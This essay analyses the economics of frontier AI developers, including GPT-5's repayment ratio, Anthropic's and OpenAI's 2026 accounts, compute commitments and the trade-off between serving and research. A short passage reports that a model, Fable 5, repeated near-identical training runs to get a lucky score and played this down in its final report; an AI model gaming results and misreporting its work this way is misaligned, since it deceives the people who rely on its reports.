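| What counts as GPT-5's cost | Billions of dollars | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training runs only | about 0.25 | about 8 |
| All research from o3's release to GPT-5's | 5 | 0.4 |
| All research from January 2025 to GPT-5's release | about 9.5 | 0.2 |

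The first row assumes that final runs took a tenth of research compute, as in 2024, and the last row applies the growth rate above to the audited total. If Amodei and Altman mean the final run when they talk about the cost of training a model, then they are right, and GPT-5 repaid its cost many times over. But a company also has to pay for the experiments it needs to decide what to run, including the ones that fail.

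Much of the research carries over to later models, which is the usual objection to counting all of it, but GPT-5 also benefited from OpenAI's earlier research. Suppose that half of the work on each model is useful for the next, and that each model costs three times as much as the one before. GPT-5 should then pay for half of its own $5 billion plus half of its predecessor's $1.7 billion, or $3.3 billion in total, which raises its r to 0.6. So the objection has some force when spending is growing quickly, because more research carries over from each model to the next than it received from the one before. The carry-over would have to be much larger than half to raise r to 1.

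A longer accounting period avoids some of this problem. Sevilla and colleagues added GPT-5.2 to the bundle. By early March 2026, it had been OpenAI's default model for three months and had earned about $2 billion in gross profit, bringing the total to $4 billion. They estimated that GPT-5.2 had needed at least two more months of research, at $1 billion or more a month, and put the combined development cost at over $7 billion. That gives an r of at most 0.57. They said another three months of sales might close the gap if the true cost was not far above $7 billion.

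### What ends a model's lifetime

GPT-5 earned about $0.5 billion of gross profit a month. If OpenAI could have kept it as the leading product for longer, with the same monthly revenue and margin, r would have grown in proportion:

| Lifetime | Gross profit (billions of dollars) | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months (actual) | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8 months | 4 | 0.8 |
| 12 months | 6 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 would have broken even after ten months, but OpenAI replaced it in its fifth. In the 2025 interview, Collison had suggested that models pay back their cost in nine to twelve months, which was a good guess for GPT-5. Amodei declined to make "any specific claims", though he said that the business looked very viable model by model.

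A longer lifetime would probably have raised r by less than the table shows, because an older model has to compete with better ones. If monthly gross profit had halved after the fourth month, r would have been 0.6 at eight months and 0.8 at twelve.

A model's lifetime most often ends because its developer releases a successor. This is also the least costly way for it to end, because most customers stay with the company. GPT-5.2 is one such successor. Its name suggests a minor update, but Sevilla and colleagues treat it as a new model because its training data ran to a later date and OpenAI reportedly built it on a new architecture. Customers can move to a new model very quickly. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* quotes an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models released since April. The remaining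 20 percent, which came partly from large companies that take time to upgrade, was still worth about $3.4 billion, more than Anthropic's entire revenue in the last quarter of 2025. A model can therefore keep earning substantial revenue after it stops being the flagship. Epoch AI's method excludes such later sales from GPT-5's revenue, but includes sales of GPT-4o and other older models during GPT-5's own four months.

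Developers can't freely choose when to replace a model, because rivals may release something better first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed the base version of GPT-5 within three months, and OpenAI reportedly produced GPT-5.2 in a "code red" effort to answer its competitors. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third, a period in which Mowshowitz thought its models had become worse relative to OpenAI's. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so measuring a model's lifetime by how long it remains the best may understate how long it can earn money.

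Open-weight models push prices down even when they are not the best available. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough chips can run it. Many companies can then sell access to the same model without having to recover the cost of training it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of serving it. A customer who needs only last year's level of ability has little reason to pay more than that. Dubach argues that such competitors shorten the period in which an expensive model can command a premium. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity skills, which gives some idea of how long the premium can last for that kind of task. GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back what it cost.

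Rivals can also shorten the lag through distillation, which means training their own models on a leading model's answers. This lets them reach a similar level while avoiding much of the cost of research. They need access to the leading model first, so most rivals can't begin until it goes on sale, the same day its developer starts to earn money from it.

Patel thought models' short lifetimes undermined Amodei's way of counting. He said a frontier developer has to train the next model to stay in business, and that without it the company would "make profit for two months" and then lose its margins. On this view, the next model's cost is closer to maintenance than to a new investment, and a company has to include it when working out whether its models are profitable. Amodei replied that spending on each new model will eventually level off, because compute cannot keep tripling every year in an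 economy that grows far more slowly. He also expected that only a few companies would be able to afford to compete, and that their models would differ enough to keep prices above cost, as in cloud computing. Patel countered that a developer's margin depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives, so it would have to keep making progress forever to keep earning.

Patel's objection is right about the present. OpenAI could not have stopped research in August 2025 and collected GPT-5's profits for ten months, given what Google released in November. But r is still useful. A developer earns back three times what it spent on a model with an r of 3. If r is 0.4, the model doesn't earn enough to pay for the next one, even if the next one costs no more than the last.

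### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

GPT-5 may have been an unusually poor case. Sevilla and colleagues note that margins can improve, and that a flagship can bring in customers and investors whose money is not counted in its own r. They do not consider GPT-5 a bad investment, and they compare OpenAI to Uber, which lost a total of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year.

Anthropic's prospectus supports the point about margins. According to Kahn, the company had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its models, a gross margin of 85 percent. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the same figure. Tunguz puts the company's 2025 margin at 40 to 50 percent. With the same sales and an 85 percent margin, GPT-5 would have earned $5.1 billion in four months and just about repaid its cost.

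The improvement came mostly from higher revenue per chip. SemiAnalysis estimates that a megawatt of Anthropic's serving capacity brought in about $16 million in 2025 and more than $60 million by October 2026. Tunguz quotes another SemiAnalysis analyst who puts the cost of that capacity at around $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. At those figures, the 2026 margin would be 75 to 83 percent, close to the one in the prospectus.

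Anthropic's revenue minus the cost of serving left $13.9 billion of gross profit in the first half of 2026. If the $9.7 billion that Kahn reports as research compute is in fact the company's whole research and development expense, which fits the other figures better, r for everything it sold in that period is roughly 1.4. This comparison is stricter than Epoch AI's because it uses the research bill for the same six months, when Anthropic was developing later and more expensive models. Most of the research behind the models on sale took place in 2025, when Anthropic's entire compute bill, including serving, was about $7.4 billion. (Sacra gives $4.4 billion for the first nine months, and the ratio of revenue to compute costs in Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, implies about $3 billion for the last quarter.) The gross profit from the first half of 2026 would have covered that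 whole bill and left $6.5 billion for researchers' pay and data.

The main doubt is whether $2.4 billion covers all of Anthropic's serving costs. The company's operating expenses for the half year were about $17 billion, of which serving and research account for $12.1 billion. Some of the other $4.9 billion must have gone to expenses such as lawyers and salespeople, but even if all of it had been spent on serving, the ratio would be 0.9, still more than twice GPT-5's.

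So Amodei's description probably fits his own company in early 2026, less than a year after he gave it, but it did not fit OpenAI in late 2025. Some of the difference is timing. OpenAI's margins may also have improved since then, but it has not published the 2026 accounts needed for the same calculation. OpenAI also serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

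The argument about customers also has some support. Rijo notes that Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning that customers it already had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. A model that wins a new customer therefore contributes to the revenue of later models, which r doesn't count. But Kahn points out that those customers can leave at any time. Their continued spending depends on the quality of the next model, so crediting all of the later revenue to the first model would give it too much credit.

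Money from investors can pay for training just as revenue can, but it does not count toward earning back a model's cost. GPT-5 may well have helped OpenAI raise the $122 billion it announced in March 2026. Investors bought a share of future profits with that money, and they will get it back only if later models earn more than they cost.

Anthropic's margins can also fall. Its spending on compute of all kinds dropped from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third. Sacra cautions that this ratio includes research and is not a gross margin, so it can't be used to tell how much of the increase came from serving. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), most of the pressure on profits came from compute that Anthropic had rented at short notice, which the company told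 investors would be replaced by cheaper long-term capacity. The roughly $600 million that Anthropic gave up through price cuts and discounts may be harder to recover, because long-term compute contracts would not change competitors' lower prices, which Nolan suggests may have forced those cuts.

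## Can sales pay for the next, larger model?

A developer can earn back the cost of a model and still not have enough money for the next one, which usually costs more. The shortfall depends on the repayment ratio, r, and the cost growth factor, g, which is the development cost of the next model divided by that of the current one.

Suppose a model costs C to develop. Over its lifetime it earns a gross profit of rC, and its successor costs gC. Sales then pay for this share of the successor:

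rC ÷ gC = r/g

The loop pays for itself only if r is at least as large as g. Here are three cases for a model that cost $1 billion:

| r | g | Gross profit (billions of dollars) | Cost of the successor (billions of dollars) | Share that sales cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 13% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 133%, a surplus of $0.5 billion |

In the first case, the model earns twice what it cost, but that covers only 20 percent of the next model's cost, and the developer has to find the rest elsewhere. In Amodei's 2026 example, where r is 3 and g is 10, sales cover 30 percent.

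The second case is roughly GPT-5, if its successor costs three times as much. OpenAI's compute tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, but it did not necessarily triple with each release. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5, and Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the research for it cost at least $2 billion, which is about what GPT-5 earned in gross profit. GPT-5 could therefore have paid for an update, but not for a much larger model.

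The condition also limits how fast spending can grow. A developer that takes no outside money can multiply its spending by at most r with each model. If each model lasts a year and has an r of 2, spending can double every year. Replacing models faster doesn't by itself speed up this growth. If the same model lasts only six months at the same monthly profit, its r falls to 1 and spending can't grow.

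### Why losses grow, and when they stop

While a model is on sale, its developer earns rC and spends gC on the successor. The model's own profit is (r − 1)C, but the company's result is (r − g)C. If r is between 1 and g, the company loses money even though every model is profitable. The loss is proportional to C, so it grows as the models get more expensive.

In the table below r is always 2, and only the growth in cost changes. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

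| Model | Its cost | Gross profit | Cost of the successor | g | Model's own profit | Company's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | −8 |
| Second | 10 | 20 | 30 | 3 | 10 | −10 |
| Third | 30 | 60 | 45 | 1.5 | 30 | 15 |
| Fourth | 45 | 90 | 45 | 1 | 45 | 45 |

The third model is no better an investment than the first, but the company becomes profitable at that point because it has stopped raising its spending so fast.

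Neither costs nor revenue can keep multiplying forever. Amodei gave Patel rough figures for the whole industry: 10 to 15 gigawatts of new compute in 2026, tripling each year to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029, at $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt. That comes to $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year by 2029. He thought spending on that scale was realistic, so on his view growth in costs may not slow for several years. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates, though not as a forecast, that if leading AI companies kept tripling their revenue, it would match the current size of the world economy in about six years.

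Slower cost growth brings a profit only if r stays high enough. If a developer stops scaling because its last big model sold badly and had an r of 0.5, sales would cover only half the cost of a replacement, even with a g of 1. As Patel objected, rivals could also use the pause to catch up and push prices down. But You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because many potential customers have yet to adopt existing ones. How long a developer could collect that revenue would depend on how soon others offered similar models for less.

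### Overlapping models and other costs

In practice, developers may have several models on sale while they develop several more. They also pay for salespeople, lawyers, offices, marketing and interest, which r and g don't include.

The simplest way to handle the overlap is to compare a company's gross profit over some period with everything it spent on development in the same period. This gives r/g for the company as a whole. (The figure of 1.4 for Anthropic in the first half of 2026 is a comparison of this kind, so it is closer to r/g than to r.) Subtracting the other costs from gross profit first gives a stricter version:

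| | Gross profit (billions of dollars) | Development (billions of dollars) | Share that sales cover | Share after other costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 5.6 | 19.2 | 29% | none |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 13.9 | 9.7 | 143% | 93% |

OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, according to the accounts Zitron published. Its costs other than serving and developing models were therefore about $7 billion. That was more than its gross profit, so sales contributed nothing to research. Anthropic's other costs were about $4.9 billion, and it came close to paying for its research out of sales.

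The last column is safer to rely on because companies choose where to record some costs. According to You and Bye, when a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price as revenue, while OpenAI books only the part it receives. If Anthropic records the platform's cut as a selling expense, its gross profit looks larger than it is, but the last column stays the same.

Both versions leave out two things. Part of the development cost is stock for employees, which helps a developer because it uses no cash. However, a developer also has to commit to compute for later models well before any of it appears as an expense.

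### Where the rest of the money comes from

Developers can sell shares. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026 and $81 billion in its stock market listing in November. Shareholders have no right to get their money back, so a company won't default if it spends that money on a model that fails. In exchange, existing owners give up part of future profits.

Developers can also borrow, but a lender expects repayment whether or not the model sells, which makes ordinary debt a poor match for an uncertain training run. Anthropic used convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment for these notes. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares that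 noteholders could claim became more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Anthropic didn't spend the $94 billion, so the figure has no bearing on whether its sales can pay for its models.

The third source is suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. According to Forlini, they also rent it compute, buy its models and sell competing ones. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip maker Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. OpenAI also buys from an investor, Microsoft, which has backed it since 2019. It paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, which was more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

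People call this circular financing because some of the money returns to the company that provided it. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends all of it renting the cloud company's chips, which cost the cloud company $6 billion to buy and run. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, but it has $6 billion less cash and owns a stake in the developer. The developer has the compute for its next model and has, in effect, paid for it with shares.

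The deal is real, since the chips exist and the developer trains a model on them. But the cloud company's $10 billion of revenue is weak evidence of demand for AI, because no outside customer has paid for anything yet. The deal also concentrates risk, because if the developer's models don't sell, the supplier loses a large customer and the value of its stake at the same time. The supplier may therefore be more willing than a bank to give the developer extra time to pay, but it may also be less able to afford the delay.

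### Sales as evidence for investors

Amodei told Patel that if a company used all of its compute for training, it would have no revenue, and without revenue it couldn't raise money or sign compute deals for the following year. That isn't strictly true, since SSI has raised about $7 billion without a product, but it may be true for companies raising tens of billions.

Revenue therefore helps to pay for the next model both directly, as cash, and by persuading investors to provide more. The second effect can be larger. At its listing Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its third-quarter revenue scaled up to a year. If investors kept to that multiple, an extra $1 billion of annualised revenue would add $22 billion to the company's value. By selling new shares worth 5 percent of that increase, the company could raise $1.1 billion, which is more than the new customers would bring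 in over a year, even before subtracting the cost of serving them.

The funding loop is sensitive to how people measure revenue. Until October 2026, the press widely reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $68 billion. Then the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a source who said the higher figure included the full value of sales through partners, to allow a comparison with Anthropic, while the lower one included only OpenAI's portion. If so, the gap came from the counting method, not a fall in sales. But shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8 percent that day, and shares in Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5 percent.

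### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic has come closest to paying for larger models with sales of current ones. These are its quarterly results in billions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are the published totals minus the later quarters.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | All operating expenses | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.4 | −1.7 |
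| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 0.97 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 17.5 | −0.57 |

Over the nine months, revenue paid for 96 percent of all expenses, including research on future models. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the second-quarter profit was the only one in seven quarters. Still, it came well ahead of plan. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic expected to break even in 2028.

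Anthropic's third-quarter loss came from a $2 billion donation-matching charge that used no cash. Without it, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan reports that adjusted profit, which excludes both that charge and stock compensation for employees, rose slightly in dollars but fell from 19 to 15 percent of revenue.

Expensive short-term compute explains most of that decline. Anthropic has not said how much extra it paid for this $5 billion of capacity, but a premium of 13 percent over its long-term contracts would equal the whole operating loss.

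So in 2026 Anthropic's sales roughly paid for its development work as it went along. The harder test is the bill for compute it has already ordered. By the end of September it had committed to $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. (Reports from the previous week give lower totals because they rely on the first version of the prospectus.) MarketWatch gives the schedule:

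| Payments due | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| By the end of September 2027 | 69.8 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 377.7 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 447.9 |

The first line is slightly more than the $68 billion Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter pace. The second averages $116 billion a year. In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. To keep to that ratio in those years, it would need about $200 billion of annual revenue, three times its recent pace. Its revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, but Anthropic expects growth to slow and told investors it could not promise that revenue would grow at all.

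Outside money gives Anthropic several years before its sales have to cover its costs. It had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, counting cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line, and then raised $81 billion in the listing. If its revenue never grew again and its costs other than compute stayed at about $22 billion a year, it would be $24 billion short in the first year and about $70 billion short in each year after that. The money would then run out in the second half of 2030.

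This rough calculation spreads the payments evenly within each period, counts employee stock as cash, and leaves out compute Anthropic has yet to order. A company with no growth for four years would probably also be losing customers. With revenue at half the recent pace, the money would last until about the middle of 2029. Either way, a bad year would not bankrupt Anthropic, because investors have already provided enough money for the next several years.

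### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI depends much more on outside money. Its revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*. 杨 (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*, reports that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. But Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts the operating loss that quarter at $13.5 billion. Revenue therefore covered 43 percent of total expenses, which were about $23.5 billion.

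OpenAI's annualised revenue then stopped growing, at about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, some 20 percent below the company's internal forecast. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and its sources mainly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding.

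OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, when revenue had already been flat for about six weeks. The model failed to restart growth, but something else must have stopped it. Neither consumers nor businesses had raised their spending as much as OpenAI expected, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean-language article on the same report. Competition is a likely cause, since Anthropic's models were popular with the same business customers. Google's well-received Neon model came out too late in November to explain much of the flat revenue.

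Two months is also a short time, and annualised revenue is an imprecise measure. Landymore says OpenAI calculates it by adding subscription income to a projection of the coming year's usage, based on recent usage. This estimate can stay flat for two months while the underlying business grows or shrinks. OpenAI pointed to newer sources of income, including advertising, which 박 puts at $3 billion a year.

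The direct cost of the shortfall is modest by OpenAI's standards. If $50 billion is 20 percent below the forecast, the forecast was $62.5 billion, so OpenAI is missing about $1 billion of revenue a month, and less than that in gross profit. The shortfall could hurt fundraising much more. OpenAI has been struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, equal to about 20 months of the missing revenue, even after cutting its target and its valuation. Forlini suggests that slowing revenue could be one reason.

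OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use $45 billion this year, so it could continue at that rate for almost three years. But its future bills are much larger. 박 reports about $750 billion of compute commitments through the end of the decade. OpenAI's revenue will be around $35 billion in 2026. In February, it forecast more than $280 billion for 2030, according to Free Malaysia Today (2026). If revenue grows by the same percentage each year to reach $280 billion, it will total about $600 billion from 2027 to 2030.

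OpenAI could therefore meet its own forecast every year and still take in $150 billion less than it owes for compute, before paying any employees. Its cash would cover most of that gap, but none would be left for other expenses. The forecast may have changed since February, and revenue would be higher if growth came early instead of steadily. Still, OpenAI appears to need new investors even if everything goes well, and two flat months make them harder to find.

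In April 2026, after OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets, the Journal reported that Friar had told colleagues she was worried about paying for future compute contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough (summarised in Capital Brief's *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors*). The Decoder added that the board had questioned Altman's strategy of locking in more and more compute, and that the $122 billion OpenAI had just raised could be gone within three years even if it met its revenue targets. Some of that money was also conditional. Altman and Friar denied that they disagreed.

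### Ordering compute years ahead

A developer has to decide how much compute to buy long before it knows how much it can sell. Amodei explained the risk to Patel in February 2026 with figures based on Anthropic. At the start of the year, its annualised revenue was around $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take one or two years to build or reserve, so Anthropic would already have to order compute for late 2027. It could order $1 trillion of compute a year, a commitment of $5 trillion over a five-year contract.

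Now suppose that revenue reaches $800 billion. It would have grown 80-fold in two years, but the company would still be $200 billion a year short, even before paying salaries. In that case, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". If revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027. If the tenfold growth came a year late, it would be $100 billion, a tenth of the compute bill.

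The example is extreme because the company orders compute that costs as much as the revenue it hopes for, which leaves no room for error. More generally, if a developer commits to compute costing a share c of its expected revenue, revenue can fall short by a share 1 − c before compute alone costs more than the company earns. If Anthropic planned to spend 58 percent of its revenue on compute, the share it spent in the third quarter, revenue could come in 42 percent below forecast before compute used up all of it. Salaries and other costs make the real margin for error smaller.

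Amodei said Anthropic had chosen to buy less than the tenfold trend would justify, accepting that it might have to turn customers away. He accused unnamed competitors of "YOLOing", or committing huge sums without working out the consequences. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compares this approach with the largest technology companies' capital spending plans for 2026, which included $200 billion at Amazon and as much as $185 billion at Google's parent company. Those companies can cover the losses from a mistake with money from their other businesses.

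Since then, Anthropic's growth has stayed close to the trend Amodei was afraid to rely on. One more quarter of 47 percent growth would bring its revenue to about $100 billion a year. It has also taken on spending commitments many times larger than the $50 billion in infrastructure spending it had announced when he spoke, and it must pay much of this whether or not it uses the compute, as Kahn reports.

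Anthropic's customers have committed to far less than it has. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales. Three months later, it owed $69.8 billion for the next twelve months alone. It has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, giving up some revenue per sale to make the total more predictable.

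### When demand differs from the forecast

Amodei told Patel that a developer's profit depends largely on its forecasting errors. In his simplified model, a company has already bought $100 billion of compute for the year. Each dollar of compute used for serving brings in $3 of revenue, and any compute customers don't need goes to research. He worked through the middle row of the table below, and the other two rows follow from the same assumptions. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

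| Revenue | Compute for serving | Compute for research | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | −25 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 225 | 75 | 25 | 125 |

A company that overestimates demand makes a loss but has plenty of compute for research, while one that underestimates demand makes a large profit but has little compute left for training its next model. A fall in sales doesn't immediately make the next model smaller, because the company already has the chips. The next model could even be larger, as long as the company has enough cash to keep paying for them.

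Contrary to this pattern, Anthropic made a loss in its third quarter despite having underestimated demand, because it bought extra compute instead of taking it from research. The model leaves out that option, so it better describes a company that can't get more chips at any price.

Price cuts also lower r, and a price war does the most harm to the companies with the lowest margins, because cutting the price of a request doesn't reduce the cost of serving it. Suppose a developer cuts prices by 20 percent and sells the same amount as before. If its gross margin was 85 percent, gross profit and r both fall by 24 percent, and it has to sell 31 percent more to make up the loss. If its margin was 30 percent, as GPT-5's was, gross profit falls by two thirds, and it has to sell three times as much.

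Anthropic gave up roughly $600 million through price cuts and discounts, slightly more than its third-quarter operating loss. It might still have lost money at the old prices, because the lower prices may have led some customers to buy more.

Compute costs less on a long contract than on a short one, but the developer has to keep paying for it even if demand falls. Anthropic is moving toward long contracts, including five-year leases worth $125.2 billion for data centres that partners will run for it alone. This will raise its margins if sales grow as it hopes, but leave it less room to cut costs if they don't.

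### What a developer could cut

Short-term compute is the easiest cost to cut after a shortfall. It made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter, so the company could have cut spending quickly in late 2026. That will be harder once long-term capacity replaces the short-term contracts.

Cancelling experiments or delaying a training run saves little cash if the developer has to pay for the chips anyway. The developer could rent them to someone else, which would work well if its customers had moved to a rival that now needed more capacity. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, renting them out would be hard because every developer would be trying to do the same.

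A company could also cut products that use a lot of compute and earn little. OpenAI closed projects including the video app Sora after it missed its targets in the spring, according to Chatly's *OpenAI Misses Revenue and User Targets as CFO Raises Concerns*. It could also limit free use, which cost it around $4 billion in 2025, but free users are the audience for its advertising and the source of many future subscribers. Cutting staff would save less cash than the accounts suggest, because much of their pay is in stock.

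Larger savings would have to come from the compute contracts. Tom's Hardware lists one between OpenAI and Oracle worth $300 billion, which is six years of OpenAI's revenue at its current pace. A supplier might agree to delay deliveries or accept shares instead of cash, since it would gain little by bankrupting one of its biggest customers. But it may have its own loans to repay for building the data centres.

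A developer can also lower g by making its next model smaller or releasing it later. This reduces the amount it has to raise, and it is the only one of these cuts that directly changes the r/g condition. But the developer would then be selling an older or weaker model against competitors that kept spending, which would lower r.

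## Selling a model, holding it back or using it inside the company

A developer that runs short of money can also try to earn more from the chips it already has. The same chip can serve customers, help develop the next model, or run the newest model for the company's own researchers. Deciding whether to release a model is therefore partly a decision about how to divide scarce chips among these uses.

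| Use of a chip | What the developer gains | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | Revenue | The same month |
| Experiments and training | A better model to sell | Months later, if the work succeeds |
| Running the newest model for researchers | Faster research | Within weeks, but no money until the next model sells |

A company's researchers can keep using a model after it goes on sale, but every customer request takes up chips that the company could have used to develop its successor.

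### Moving chips between serving and research

Suppose a developer uses one gigawatt of computing capacity to serve customers and another for research. Each megawatt of serving brings in $5 million a month, about what SemiAnalysis estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, so sales are $5 billion a month. Developing the next model takes six months on the research gigawatt.

The developer now moves 200 megawatts from research to serving, and customers buy all of the extra capacity. The remaining 800 megawatts take 7.5 months to finish the research. Over that time the extra sales are:

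200 megawatts × $5 million × 7.5 months = $7.5 billion

In exchange, the next model arrives 1.5 months late. The move pays off if that model would have added less than $5 billion a month to sales ($7.5 billion ÷ 1.5), so research is the better use of the chips only if the next model would at least double the company's sales.

The threshold is the amount that all the research chips together could earn by serving customers, however many of them the developer moves. If it moves 500 megawatts of chips, the research takes a year, which is a delay of six months, and the extra sales come to $30 billion. The threshold is therefore still $5 billion per month of delay.

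Doubling sales is hard, but Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 alone, partly because of new chips and new customers for older models. The example also favours serving because it assumes that extra capacity sells at the old price and that rivals release nothing better during the delay.

### Could a developer become profitable within months?

The same arithmetic supports an argument that AI companies' losses are largely voluntary. A developer pays for its chips however it uses them, so nearly all the added revenue from switching some of them to serving customers is profit. If investors lost patience, the developer could switch enough chips to become profitable within months.

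This is plausible for Anthropic. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $567 million. At $15 million in sales per megawatt per quarter, it could have covered that loss by using another 38 megawatts to serve customers, probably less than 2 percent of the compute it was paying for. There was enough demand, but Anthropic rented extra capacity at short notice instead of taking chips from its researchers. When a developer can rent more chips, keeping one for research costs it the rent on a replacement, which may be much less than the sales the chip could have brought in.

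The argument is weaker for OpenAI. To cover its expenses in the same quarter, it would have had to sell more than twice as much at the same cost. Extra serving capacity helps only if customers buy it, and OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after that quarter.

Even with enough demand, the profit might not last. A developer that moved most of its research chips to serving customers in January would still be selling its January model in July, competing with whatever its rivals had released since. Moving chips could get a company through a few bad months, but it would have done less research on its next model.

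### What else a release brings, and what it gives away

Users give a developer information it can't easily get from its own staff. If customers allow it, the developer can train later models on records of which answers users accept or reject. Many businesses don't want a supplier to keep their data, which may be why Mowshowitz lists data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model among the causes of the company's weak third quarter. A firm that builds a coding tool on another company's model can also see which suggestions programmers keep, information the model's developer may not receive.

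Outsiders also find faults in a company's models. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 a research project and found that it had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. The model had written that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing. Anthropic could have found this problem itself, but no company can test every use that its customers and critics will think of.

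Selling a model also gets customers used to it. They write software around it and train their staff to use it, so many will try its successor first. But a bad release can damage the developer's reputation, a risk it avoids by keeping the model in-house.

Rivals learn from a release too. They see that a new ability is possible, so they know what is worth trying, and they can roughly guess the model's size from its speed and price. They can also distil it, which means training their own model on its outputs, as Anthropic accused MiniMax of doing with Claude. If a company kept a model private for six months, a rival that depends on copying would lose up to six months, but a rival already close to the same result through its own research would lose much less.

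In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the details were confidential and could help competitors move faster.

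### When a model is worth more inside the company

A model that is good at AI research can shorten the wait for its successor. Suppose the developer in the example takes 100 megawatts from serving, instead of from research, and uses them to run its newest model for its researchers. It gives up $500 million of sales a month. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much faster the research goes:

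| Effect on research | Time to the next model | Sales given up | Extra monthly sales needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 months | $3 billion | Never breaks even |
| 25% faster | 4.8 months | $2.4 billion | $2 billion |
| Twice as fast | 3 months | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

If the pace doubles, the next model only has to raise sales by 10 percent to justify the move, which is much easier than doubling them.

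A company that reserves chips for its own use could still sell the model with whatever capacity was left. The reason to withhold the model altogether is that competitors could buy it. If a model doubles the pace of research for anyone who uses it, a developer that sells it to rivals may get no further ahead of them. Its contracts can forbid customers to build competing models, but that work would be hard to tell apart from ordinary programming.

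A developer might also keep a model to itself and use it to earn money in another industry. For example, a trading firm could make a lot of money if it alone had a model that could read a company's earnings report and predict how the share price would move. If a hundred firms had the model, the price would move before any of them could earn much, so the developer might do better by trading alone than by selling access to all of them. It would need capital, licences and experienced traders. For most customers, a model is just as useful when others have it too, as when two hospitals use the same model to read scans.

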